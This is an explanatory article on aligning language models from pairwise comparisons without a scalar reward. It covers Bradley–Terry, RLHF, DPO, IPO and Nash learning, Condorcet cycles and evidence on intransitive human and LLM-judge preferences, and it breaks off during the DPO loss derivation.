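# Aligning language models without a scalar reward: methods and their statistical properties

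## What does it mean to align a language model without a reward?

Language models first learn from large collections of text, which makes them good at continuing a passage but less reliable at giving the answer a person wants. In machine learning, alignment usually means the further training that narrows this gap. Much of this training relies on comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual method turns these choices into a reward, one number per response, and then trains the model to produce responses with high rewards. Since 2023, researchers have proposed methods that leave out some or all of this reward. The methods differ in what they leave out, and this affects how the trained model behaves.

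### Comparisons and preference probabilities

Suppose a student asks a model how to answer a professor's email about an overdue assignment. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar prompt to illustrate comparison data, with a polite draft preferred over advice to say you were busy. Now suppose there are three responses that are more closely matched. A is a full draft with an apology, a reason and a new date. B is a two-line draft. C is only advice on what to mention.

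Each record in the dataset holds the prompt, the winner and the loser. Collecting data in this form makes sense because people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason for learning from judgments at all.

P(A ≻ B) is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A to B. If three annotators in four prefer the full draft to the short one, P(A ≻ B) = 0.75. It would also be 0.75 if all annotators held the same view but each picked A only three times out of four. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) treat the randomness as coming from which annotator is drawn. Zeng and colleagues describe random-utility models, first applied to perception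 and urban transport, in which the randomness comes from the act of choosing. In these models, a decision maker has a fixed score for each option, and noise disturbs the scores each time. A dataset with one comparison per person cannot distinguish between these accounts. Standard practice relies on the noise account, and Halpern and colleagues object that it treats a conflict of values as measurement error.

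The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, ties the probabilities to scores:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring y to y' equal the difference of the two scores. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. If C has a score of 0, B has 1.10 and A has 2.20, then P(B ≻ C) and P(A ≻ B) are both 0.75, and P(A ≻ C) is 0.90. Under this assumption, the first two probabilities determine the third. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged.

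### Two-stage RLHF

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a reference policy π_ref, typically a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. A policy here is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

The first stage fits a reward model r to the comparisons by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry. The reward model is a neural network, often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

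The second stage trains the policy π to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a response drawn from π and both terms average over prompts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away. The penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. β sets its weight.

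If the policy can take any form, the optimal policy π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Suppose π_ref gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. With the scores above and β = 1, the optimal policy answers A 69% of the time, B 23% and C 8%. With β = 0.5, these probabilities become 89%, 10% and 1%.

Developers cannot compute this directly for a real language model because it has astronomically many possible responses. They approximate it with reinforcement learning, repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them, and adjusting the policy. Researchers first looked for simpler methods because this process requires several large models and constant sampling.

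### What a method can leave out

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identify two approximations in RLHF. The first is that scores for single responses can replace preferences between pairs. The second is that a reward model fitted to the collected comparisons still gives sensible scores to new responses the policy produces during training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on the comparisons with a classification loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The policy still contains scores. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives each response an implicit reward of β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and DPO fits these rewards to the data under the Bradley–Terry model. In the example, the 69/23/8 policy has implicit rewards of 0.73, −0.37 and −1.47. These are the old scores shifted down by a constant, so the gaps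 are still 1.10. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is accurate, and switching to DPO does not avoid the limits of scoring.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, also does without a reward model, and it drops Bradley–Terry from the objective. It maximises the policy's probability of winning against responses from a fixed distribution μ, again with a KL penalty. This objective doesn't require log-odds to add up, but it still gives each response a score, its average win rate against μ. If μ is uniform over the three responses, and a response ties with itself, the scores are 0.72 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.28 for C. These are much closer together than the Bradley–Terry scores, so at β = 1 the target policy is 41/33/26 under IPO and 69/23/8 under DPO. The same β therefore moves the policy much less under IPO, which matters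 when a paper compares the methods at equal settings.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) compares responses in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a preference model that takes two responses and outputs the probability that the first beats the second. The goal is then a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this framework, the quality of a response or policy is defined only relative to an opponent.

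| Method | Separate reward model | Bradley–Terry in the objective | Score for a single response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes, the fitted reward |
| DPO | No | Yes | Yes, the implicit reward |
| IPO | No | No | Yes, the average win rate against μ |
| NLHF | No, but a separate preference model | No | No |

IPO and NLHF differ less than the table suggests. NLHF still gives a reinforcement-learning algorithm a numerical reward. In Munos and colleagues' version, the reward for a response is its probability of beating a response from an opponent policy. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) proposes a similar reward, the share of the policy's other outputs that a response beats. A response's reward changes during training because the opponent does, whereas IPO has a fixed score because its opponent is fixed. Munos and colleagues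 point out that an online version of IPO approximates a Nash solution.

### Targets, sample complexity and coverage

With unlimited comparisons, each method converges to some policy, called its target. A procedure is consistent if its estimate approaches the true quantity as the data grow. Bradley–Terry fitting is guaranteed to be consistent only when the true preferences follow the model, in which case, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note, the fitted probabilities converge to the true ones. Even a consistent method may have a poor target. For example, IPO could recover its target exactly, but a developer might still think that the average win rate against μ was the wrong thing to maximise.

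Sample complexity is the number of comparisons a method needs to come within a given distance of its target. For a single pair with P(A ≻ B) = 0.75, estimating the probability to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 290 independent comparisons, and halving the error takes four times as many. Assuming Bradley–Terry reduces the number needed, because comparisons of A with B and of B with C already determine the probability that A beats C. Without this assumption, a method needs comparisons of A with C or has to generalise from similar pairs. For a hundred responses to one prompt, Bradley–Terry leaves 99 score differences to estimate, compared with 4,950 separate pairwise probabilities without it. Dropping the score therefore increases the amount of data needed, although neural networks share information across prompts and responses, so the real gap is probably much smaller than the gap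 between these counts. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces the data efficiency of Bradley–Terry learning to the margins of the pairwise preferences and to how well the compared pairs connect the responses.

Coverage concerns which responses the data contain. If annotators hardly ever saw C, the comparisons are poor evidence about a policy that often answers with C. When the compared responses come from π_ref, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). If π_ref produces C once in a thousand times, a policy that always gives C has a ratio of 1,000. Their global coverage condition requires a single bound on the ratio that holds for every possible policy, and they prove that DPO needs this condition to reach the optimal policy. For RLHF with fresh sampling, a bound for policies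 close to π_ref is enough. Coverage is harder to achieve for NLHF because the data should also include responses from rival policies.

### Two failures under one name

A method is misspecified when no member of the model class it fits matches the process that produced the data. The misspecification can be in the preference model or in the policy. These call for different remedies, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean. Halpern and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry model correctly specified when the preferences follow it. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, assume that the preferences do follow it, but find that the policy is misspecified.

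The problem is a model class that is too small. For example, a policy might have a single adjustable parameter, so that raising the log-probability of B relative to C lowers that of A relative to C by the same amount. The policy starts with equal probabilities for all three responses, the Bradley–Terry scores are the same as above, and nearly all the comparisons are between B and C. At β = 1, DPO matches the 75% preference for B over C but cuts the probability of A, the best response, from 33% to about 8%. This happens even though the data are unlimited and free of error and a true score exists. A real language model has billions of parameters, but it has far more possible responses than parameters, so its size does not by itself rule out the problem. Reward models can also be affected. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that when a reward model is linear in fixed features,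 the fitted reward can rank two responses in the wrong order even if every annotator prefers the same one.

In the other situation, no score fits the preferences themselves. Suppose a third of the annotators want something thorough and ready to send, and rank the responses A, B, C. Another third want brevity and rank them B, C, A. The rest would rather write the email themselves, or failing that cut down a long draft, and rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern, known in voting theory as a Condorcet cycle. If all pairs are compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three responses equal scores and wrongly predicts 50% for every pair. Neither a larger network nor more data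 would correct these predictions.

The cycle violates none of IPO's assumptions, but IPO's scores now depend heavily on μ. If 80% of the opponents drawn from μ are B and the rest are split evenly, A has the highest average win rate, at 0.62. If 80% are C instead, B has the highest, also at 0.62. A preference model with two inputs can represent the cycle exactly.

### Origins in voting theory and dueling bandits

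Voting theory has long studied how to choose among options using only comparisons. One solution is to choose at random from a suitable probability distribution. Halpern and colleagues trace this solution to Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn, who studied maximal lotteries, which are probability distributions over candidates that no other distribution beats on average when majorities decide. For the cycle above, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a small experiment with cyclic preferences over three colours, in which a language model trained on this principle named each colour about 33% of the time.

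Machine learning researchers reached the same solution through work on web search. A search engine can mix two rankings of results, see which one the user clicks on more, and learn which is better without learning how good either is. In the dueling-bandits problem, which Yue and colleagues formulated in 2009 as an abstract version of this, a learner repeatedly picks two actions and sees only which one wins. Earlier work mostly assumed that some single action beats all the others. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, doubted this because a population can have cyclic preferences even when none of its members do. They proposed the von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that wins at least half its duels against any other policy. It always exists, by von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games, and duplicating an action does not affect it. NLHF seeks the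 same solution with language models as the policies.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) dates preference learning within reinforcement learning to two independent papers from 2011. For a long time, almost nobody working in this area trained policies directly on preferences. A separate reward model had practical advantages, since developers could test it in isolation and use it to score any amount of output that no human had labelled. Interest in training directly on preferences revived with language models. Rafailov and colleagues cite the von Neumann winner as a forerunner, but note that a dueling-bandit learner receives preference labels as it learns, while a language model usually learns from a fixed batch of comparisons.

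## When can a group's preferences be reduced to one score?

In the Condorcet cycle from the email example, three equal groups of annotators each have a consistent ranking, yet two thirds of all annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A person with a ranking can agree with at most two of "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the three proportions sum to at most 2. At least one majority in any such cycle must therefore be two thirds or smaller, and small majorities are hard to tell from noise.

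Whether one score can represent a group's preferences depends on what the score has to reproduce. It may only need to rank the responses in the order that majorities favour. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it must also give the correct probability that one response is preferred to the other in every pair. Papers use words such as "represent" and "capture" for both requirements, but the conditions for meeting them are different.

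### The majority order

Liu and colleagues use the weaker requirement, under which a reward r captures the group's preferences if r(y) > r(y'), by any amount, whenever a majority prefers y to y'. They prove that, when no pair is tied, such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

If the majority preferences contain a cycle, no score can represent them. In the example, the reward would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which no numbers satisfy. If there is no cycle and the number of responses is finite, we can construct a score. We start at any response, move to one that beats it, and continue until we reach a response that nothing beats. We must eventually reach one because, without a cycle, the path never returns to an earlier response. We give that response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest, assigning a lower score each time. The resulting scores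 agree with every majority.

To check whether a group's preferences contain a cycle, we only need to look for cycles of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle, and repeating it leaves a cycle of three.

Statisticians call the absence of such cycles weak stochastic transitivity. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) gives the usual definition, which also covers ties: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.

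### The probabilities

Bradley–Terry demands more, because the preference log-odds have to equal differences between scores. Around any three responses, these differences cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

The cycle sum for three responses A, B and C is the log-odds of A over B, plus those of B over C, plus those of C over A. If it is not zero, no scores can match all three probabilities. If it is zero for every triple, we can give any one response a score of zero and score each of the others by its log-odds of beating that response. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this equivalence in general, provided that no preference is completely certain, and calls the average squared cycle sum the triangle-curl.

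In the Condorcet example, each of the three log-odds is log 2 (about 0.69), so the cycle sum is 3 log 2 (about 2.08).

Preferences without a cycle can fail this test too. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. Then P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C) and P(A ≻ C) are all 0.6. The majority order is A, B, C, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 reproduce it. But under Bradley–Terry, if P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) are both 0.6, P(A ≻ C) must be about 0.69. The cycle sum is therefore 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.41 instead of 0. Changing the curve that links scores to probabilities does not help much. The Thurstone model, which uses the normal distribution, also predicts about 0.69.

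Two camps with opposite tastes are enough to produce this failure, so it is probably much more common than a cycle. It also affects training, even though the order is right, because the target policy in two-stage RLHF depends on the gaps between scores. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, a Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives a policy that answers A 43% of the time. With only the A–B and B–C comparisons, the figure is 47%. If Bradley–Terry held and data were unlimited, both sets of comparisons would give the same policy.

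### How likely are cycles in theory?

Liu and colleagues also argue that cycles are nearly unavoidable. Suppose that m labelers each rank n responses, where m and n are at least 3, and that one response beats another when most of the m labelers rank it higher. If each labeler's ranking is uniformly random, the probability of at least one Condorcet cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on m or n.

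Three labelers can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle. If all 216 are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Triples that share no responses are independent, and n responses can be divided into ⌊n/3⌋ of them, so the chance that none of these is cyclic is (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋. The chance of a cycle somewhere is therefore at least about 85% with 100 responses and 99.7% with 300. On average, though, 17 in 18 triples are still free of cycles.

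Uniformly random rankings imply that no response is better than any other. Liu and colleagues therefore prove a second version under the Luce model, in which each response i has a positive weight λᵢ. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The bound has the same form if all weights lie between two fixed positive limits, but c₁ and c₂ now depend on these limits and on m.

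In both versions the probability approaches one as the number of responses grows, with the panel of labelers held fixed. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe the result as a limit in the size of the annotator pool, which is a misreading. Under the Luce model, a larger pool has the opposite effect. The model implies

P(i ≻ j) = λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ),

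which is Bradley–Terry with log λ as the score. If the weights are distinct, an unlimited population has no cycles at all. The cycles in the theorem come from the finite panel, whose majorities sometimes differ from those of the population.

Weights of 9, 3 and 1 give the probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.90 from the first email example. With these weights, a panel of three labelers produces a cycle about 0.8% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so less than one time in a million.

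More responses make the panel's task harder because the weights must fit between the same limits, so many end up almost equal. Suppose 100 responses have scores spread evenly between those of C and A. Each would beat the one just below it only 50.6% of the time, and a panel would need about 31,000 labelers to get one such majority right with 97.5% probability. Near-ties also make cycles more likely. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) considers random rankings in which every pairwise vote happens to be almost tied. For three options, the chance of a cycle then approaches one in four, the same as if a coin toss decided each pair.

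Liu and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a reward model cannot fully capture human preferences. This is fair if the target is every majority verdict of a fixed panel, such as a board of three doctors who rank hundreds of answers. But a reward model usually estimates P(y ≻ y'), the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y'. The theorem assumes the Luce model, under which Bradley–Terry gives this probability exactly, so a perfect reward exists for the population.

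A population can still be cyclic for other reasons, as the three equal groups show. Liu and colleagues simulated populations, treating every possible division among the six rankings as equally likely, and found cycles in about 6% of cases. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the exact figure, 1/16. These cycles do not come from a small panel. But real populations are not divided at random, so how often people's preferences are cyclic is an empirical question.

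### The cost of forcing a score

A developer can fit a single score even if no single score can represent the group's preferences. The natural way to measure the resulting error is by the logistic loss, the average of −log of the probability that the model assigned to the observed choice. The excess loss is this loss minus the loss of a model that uses the true probabilities. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural.

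In the Condorcet example, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts 50% for each pair, which gives a loss of 0.693 nats per comparison. Predicting the true two-thirds probabilities would give a loss of 0.637, so the excess is about 0.057 nats. The table compares this excess with those of the two examples that have no cycle, assuming equal numbers of comparisons for each pair.

| True P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C), P(A ≻ C) | Condorcet cycle | Cycle sum | Best Bradley–Terry fit | Excess loss (nats) |
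|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.90 | No | 0 | Exact | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | No | 0.41 | 0.57, 0.57, 0.63 | 0.002 |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | Yes | 2.08 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.057 |

The cycle sum in the last row is about five times that in the second, and the loss is about 26 times as large. This is because the loss grows roughly with the square of the cycle sum. Wills and colleagues turn the pattern into a bound. They score each response by its average log-odds against a randomly drawn alternative. The differences between these scores are the closest that any score can come to the true log-odds in mean squared error, and the error that remains is one third of the average squared cycle sum. Since the logistic loss curves by at most 1/4, the excess loss is at most one eighth of the squared error. If the model can represent these scores, the two factors together give

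excess loss ≤ (1/24) × average squared cycle sum.

If it cannot, the bound has a further term for the model's limited capacity.

For a lower bound, Wills and colleagues assume that all true and predicted probabilities lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ. The excess loss is then at least δ²/6 times the average squared cycle sum. They average over responses drawn independently, so a response can be paired with itself, which adds no excess loss. With these pairs included, the Condorcet example has an average excess loss of 0.038 nats, between the lower bound of 0.018 (with δ just under one third) and the upper bound of 0.040.

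The lower bound holds for a neural network of any depth or width, as long as its scores stay within a fixed range. A larger network reduces the error from limited capacity, and more data reduce the estimation error, but neither reduces the error due to the cycle sum. The bound applies to DPO, which Wills and colleagues study, and to reward models, since both fit differences between scores with the same loss. It weakens quickly as preferences become lopsided. If some probabilities are close to 99%, δ can be no more than about 0.01, and the lower bound is less than 0.00002 times the average squared cycle sum.

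A fitted score can have excess loss and still order every pair correctly, as it does in the 60/60/60 example. Wills and colleagues consider how often a policy trained by DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference policy. In the Condorcet example, making the majority's choice for each pair would match annotators 67% of the time. A strict ranking of the three responses can agree with at most two of the three majorities, for an accuracy of 56%. The fit with the lowest loss ties all three responses, so its accuracy is only 50%.

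### Richer representations expose more disagreement

So far, every response could have its own score. A real reward model first converts a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from the embedding, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues show that the excess loss then splits exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost arises because no score fits the preferences between responses with different embeddings.

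Suppose an embedding records only whether a response is a draft that the student could send. It then represents A and B identically, and C differently. A beats C a third of the time and B beats C two thirds of the time, so on average the drafts beat C half the time. Equal scores fit this average exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and the whole 0.057 nats is embedding loss. An embedding that separates all three responses has no embedding loss, but it preserves the cycle, so the whole 0.057 nats becomes agreement cost.

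Dong and colleagues proved a general version of this tradeoff. If each larger embedding keeps all the distinctions in the smaller ones, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls as the embedding grows, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They also tested the tradeoff on synthetic preferences and three human datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (judgments of chatbot answers). They represented the items with two pretrained text encoders, varied the number of dimensions, and fitted one Bradley–Terry score to each group of items that the embedding did not distinguish. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, both for a separate reward and for DPO's implicit reward.

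The theory predicts the two opposite trends, but it does not explain the intermediate optimum. A finer embedding can always reproduce a coarser one's scores by giving equal scores to the responses that the coarser one merged. With exact fitting, unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the lowest achievable total therefore cannot rise as the embedding gets finer. In the email example it stays at 0.057. If the total rises in an experiment, the likely cause is the fitting, for example incomplete optimisation or limits on the scores. The tradeoff alone is not a good reason to choose a weaker encoder.

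The agreement cost can be positive without any cycle, as in the 60/60/60 example, so it is not a count of cycles either. On Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench, Bradley–Terry misses more of people's preferences as the model distinguishes more items, but these results don't show how often those preferences are cyclic.

Dong and colleagues also ask whether training the embedding and the reward together over several rounds would find the best balance. In their model, each round shifts the responses towards those with high rewards, and the next round of comparisons uses the new mix. They prove that neither part of the loss is guaranteed to shrink, and that the process can settle only where all remaining responses have the same reward. Their update has no penalty for moving away from a reference policy, so the second result may not hold for ordinary RLHF.

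### Cycles in human judgments

Counting cycles in real data is difficult because noise produces them even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. If voters prefer A to B with probability 0.75, B to C with probability 0.75, and A to C with probability 0.90, then one independent vote on each pair produces a cycle 11% of the time. *Game Arena* (2026) illustrates the problem with wins and losses, rather than preferences, from games of Werewolf between language models. Samples of 1,000 games averaged about two cycles each, while the full dataset contained none.

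Failing to find a cycle also proves little. Toyoda points out that most tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so a dataset can pass simply because it is small. Toyoda's own test takes a violation as the null hypothesis and supports transitivity only if the data rule out a violation in every triple. In the 60/60/60 example, this would take about 105 comparisons of each pair at the 5% level, even if the observed shares matched the true ones exactly. Preference datasets rarely have close to that many labels for the same two responses.

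The largest body of human evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) analysed 1.8 million of these votes on 129 models. It starts from an old idea in choice theory, that people choose between two nearly identical options more consistently than the options' overall scores would suggest, because the options differ in only a few details. This idea can be tested on language models because they come in families of near-copies.

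Bakshi and colleagues modelled the log-odds of one model beating a related model as a multiple of the difference in their scores, with the multiplier set to 1 for unrelated models. The multiplier was 1.37 for versions of the same model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes within a generation (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same lab (1.01 to 1.19). For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%. The multipliers depend partly on how ties are handled, and fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06 when the researchers counted a tie as half a win for each model. The effect was in the same direction in a smaller set of votes from 2025.

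These results are a large-scale example of Bradley–Terry ranking models in the right order but getting the probabilities wrong. The correction rescales the log-odds by a positive multiplier, which never changes which model is ahead, so the corrected Bradley–Terry model contains no cycles. It predicted new votes better than plain Bradley–Terry, mostly because it also modelled ties, and it barely changed the leaderboard. Allowing cycles improved predictions of new votes very little. Bakshi and colleagues are cautious about extending this to RLHF because Arena compares whole models across many prompts, whereas a reward model compares responses to one prompt. Averaging over prompts could hide cycles on individual ones.

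The Arena data contain at least one apparent cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) examined 33,000 early conversations with 20 models and found a cycle among three low-ranked ones: gpt4all-13b-snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and chatglm-6b. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists the same triple as a violation of weak stochastic transitivity, but it uses the same Arena data, so the second result is not independent confirmation. The 20 models form 190 pairs, with an average of about 174 votes per pair. The standard error for an average pair is therefore nearly 4 percentage points, and a few narrow majorities could easily have gone the other way.

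*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) finds that when one Chatbot Arena model beats a second and the second beats a third, a Bradley–Terry ranking keeps them in that order 77.29% of the time. The remaining 23% is not a cycle rate, because it includes cases without a cycle where the ranking places a model above one that narrowly beat it.

Elections and polls provide more data on cycles, though among candidates and other options rather than responses. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that Condorcet's paradox can occur but probably isn't widespread. Recent datasets mostly record whether there is a Condorcet winner. If there isn't one, the cause can be a tie or a cycle, and even if there is one, the losing options can form a cycle. In *BallotRank* (2026), all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States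 had a Condorcet winner, compared with 73.62% of 22,309 polls on a free website. The polls that had a winner averaged 9 options and 33 ballots, so ties and small electorates may explain much of the difference.

The data in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) can be used to separate ties from cycles. In 86% of the elections, one option beats every other, and in a further 8%, an option never loses but ties at least once. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to some other option, so following the losses from one option to the next eventually leads back to an earlier one, forming a cycle. Among rankings of cities, the share of elections in which every option loses to another is 35%. The collection includes results from Formula 1 and the Tour de France, so the 6% does not measure human preferences alone.

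Elections may also be a poor guide to language models because elections have few options and many voters. A model can produce an enormous number of responses to a single prompt, and only a handful of people will compare them. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner exists 98% of the time with three options but only 59% with 50.

Very few studies have directly measured cycles in people's preferences between responses to the same prompt. This requires several people to compare the same three responses, and most datasets lack such comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, describes the obstacles. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, has only one participant per conversation, and HelpSteer2 provides combined scores without annotator identities. In one corpus with repeated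 labels, two experts who judged the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so two judgments often don't produce a majority.

Some human data show several conflicting rankings but do not provide a cycle rate. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used a model to divide votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, among three orderings. One, with 59% of the votes, protects children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protects law-abiding people of high status, and the third has 15%. If everyone followed one of these orderings without error, the 59% would decide every pair and there would be no cycles. Real votes are noisier, so the fitted shares alone do not show whether cycles occur.

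### Cycles in labels from language models

Many preference datasets now use a language model in place of human annotators. This makes cycles easier to measure because a researcher can ask the same model about as many pairs as needed. However, the results describe the model's preferences and can't replace measurements of human preferences.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, asked two Llama 3 models to compare responses from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and varied the order of the responses to reduce position bias. They counted a sample as intransitive if the model preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. This happened in 10.8% of samples for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter model. When told to judge only how well the responses followed the prompt, the models had rates of 8.5% and 6.0%. All four rates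 are no higher than the 11% that a noisy judge with perfectly consistent scores produces in the example above, so the rates alone do not show that the models' underlying preferences are cyclic.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had a language model compare answers from triplets of models to the same instructions. Its judgments were non-transitive in all four scenarios tested, which differed in how far apart the models were in ability. This happened even with models of clearly different strength, including a triplet with win rates of 51.3%, 26.5% and 14.7% on a public leaderboard.

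Chawla and colleagues tested directly whether noise is a sufficient explanation. They had seven openly available models compare every pair of items in sets of 50, repeating each comparison with four versions of the prompt and both orders of presentation. In two subjective tasks, the models chose the funnier joke or whom a car should sacrifice. In the other two tasks, which had correct answers, they compared the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes.

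Chawla and colleagues tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which says that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Any model with one score per item and independent noise has this property. They measured the average shortfall from this standard and compared it with 1,000 simulated datasets in which a single score determined all the probabilities. The shortfall was larger than noise could explain for nearly every model and task, and it remained when they held the prompt and the order fixed. In the sacrifice task, the typical excess ranged from 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points depending on the model. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was only 0.02 points.

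A shortfall of this kind can occur without a cycle. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.65, for example, violate strong stochastic transitivity but keep the majority order intact. There were also clear cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that a model switches between several consistent orderings, much as a population contains several groups. A mixture of up to five orderings usually predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ordering. They acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar results. Strong stochastic transitivity can fail even with a single ordering if people or models judge similar items more decisively than dissimilar ones, as the near-copies on Chatbot Arena illustrate.

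The factual tasks suggest that some of these inconsistencies are unrelated to values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its inferred orderings and 41st in the dominant one. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7%. The model's knowledge of Denver was unreliable, so a dataset labelled by such a judge can contain cycles even when everyone who knew the facts would give the same ranking.

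Researchers also build preference cycles on purpose. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) selected triples from UltraFeedback in which A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. Its four test sets, of 216 to 363 examples each, are useful for checking whether a preference model can represent a cycle. They can't be used to estimate how often a judge with a fixed criterion would produce one, because the criterion changes from one pair to the next.

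## How do DPO and its relatives learn from comparisons?

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective with a few lines of algebra, and most later methods change one of those lines.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

For a single prompt, the second stage of RLHF maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Written out with its normalising constant Z, the optimal policy is

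π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

To see why π* is optimal, we take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Substituting this into J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Given any policy, we can use the formula for r(y) in reverse to find a reward for which that policy is optimal. Computing Z would require summing over every possible response, but Z is the same for all responses to a prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the β log Z terms cancel. In the email example with β = 1, Z is 4.33, so each implicit reward differs from the original score by log Z, or 1.47.

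DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and applies the usual loss for reward models. For a comparison with winner w and loser l, the loss is

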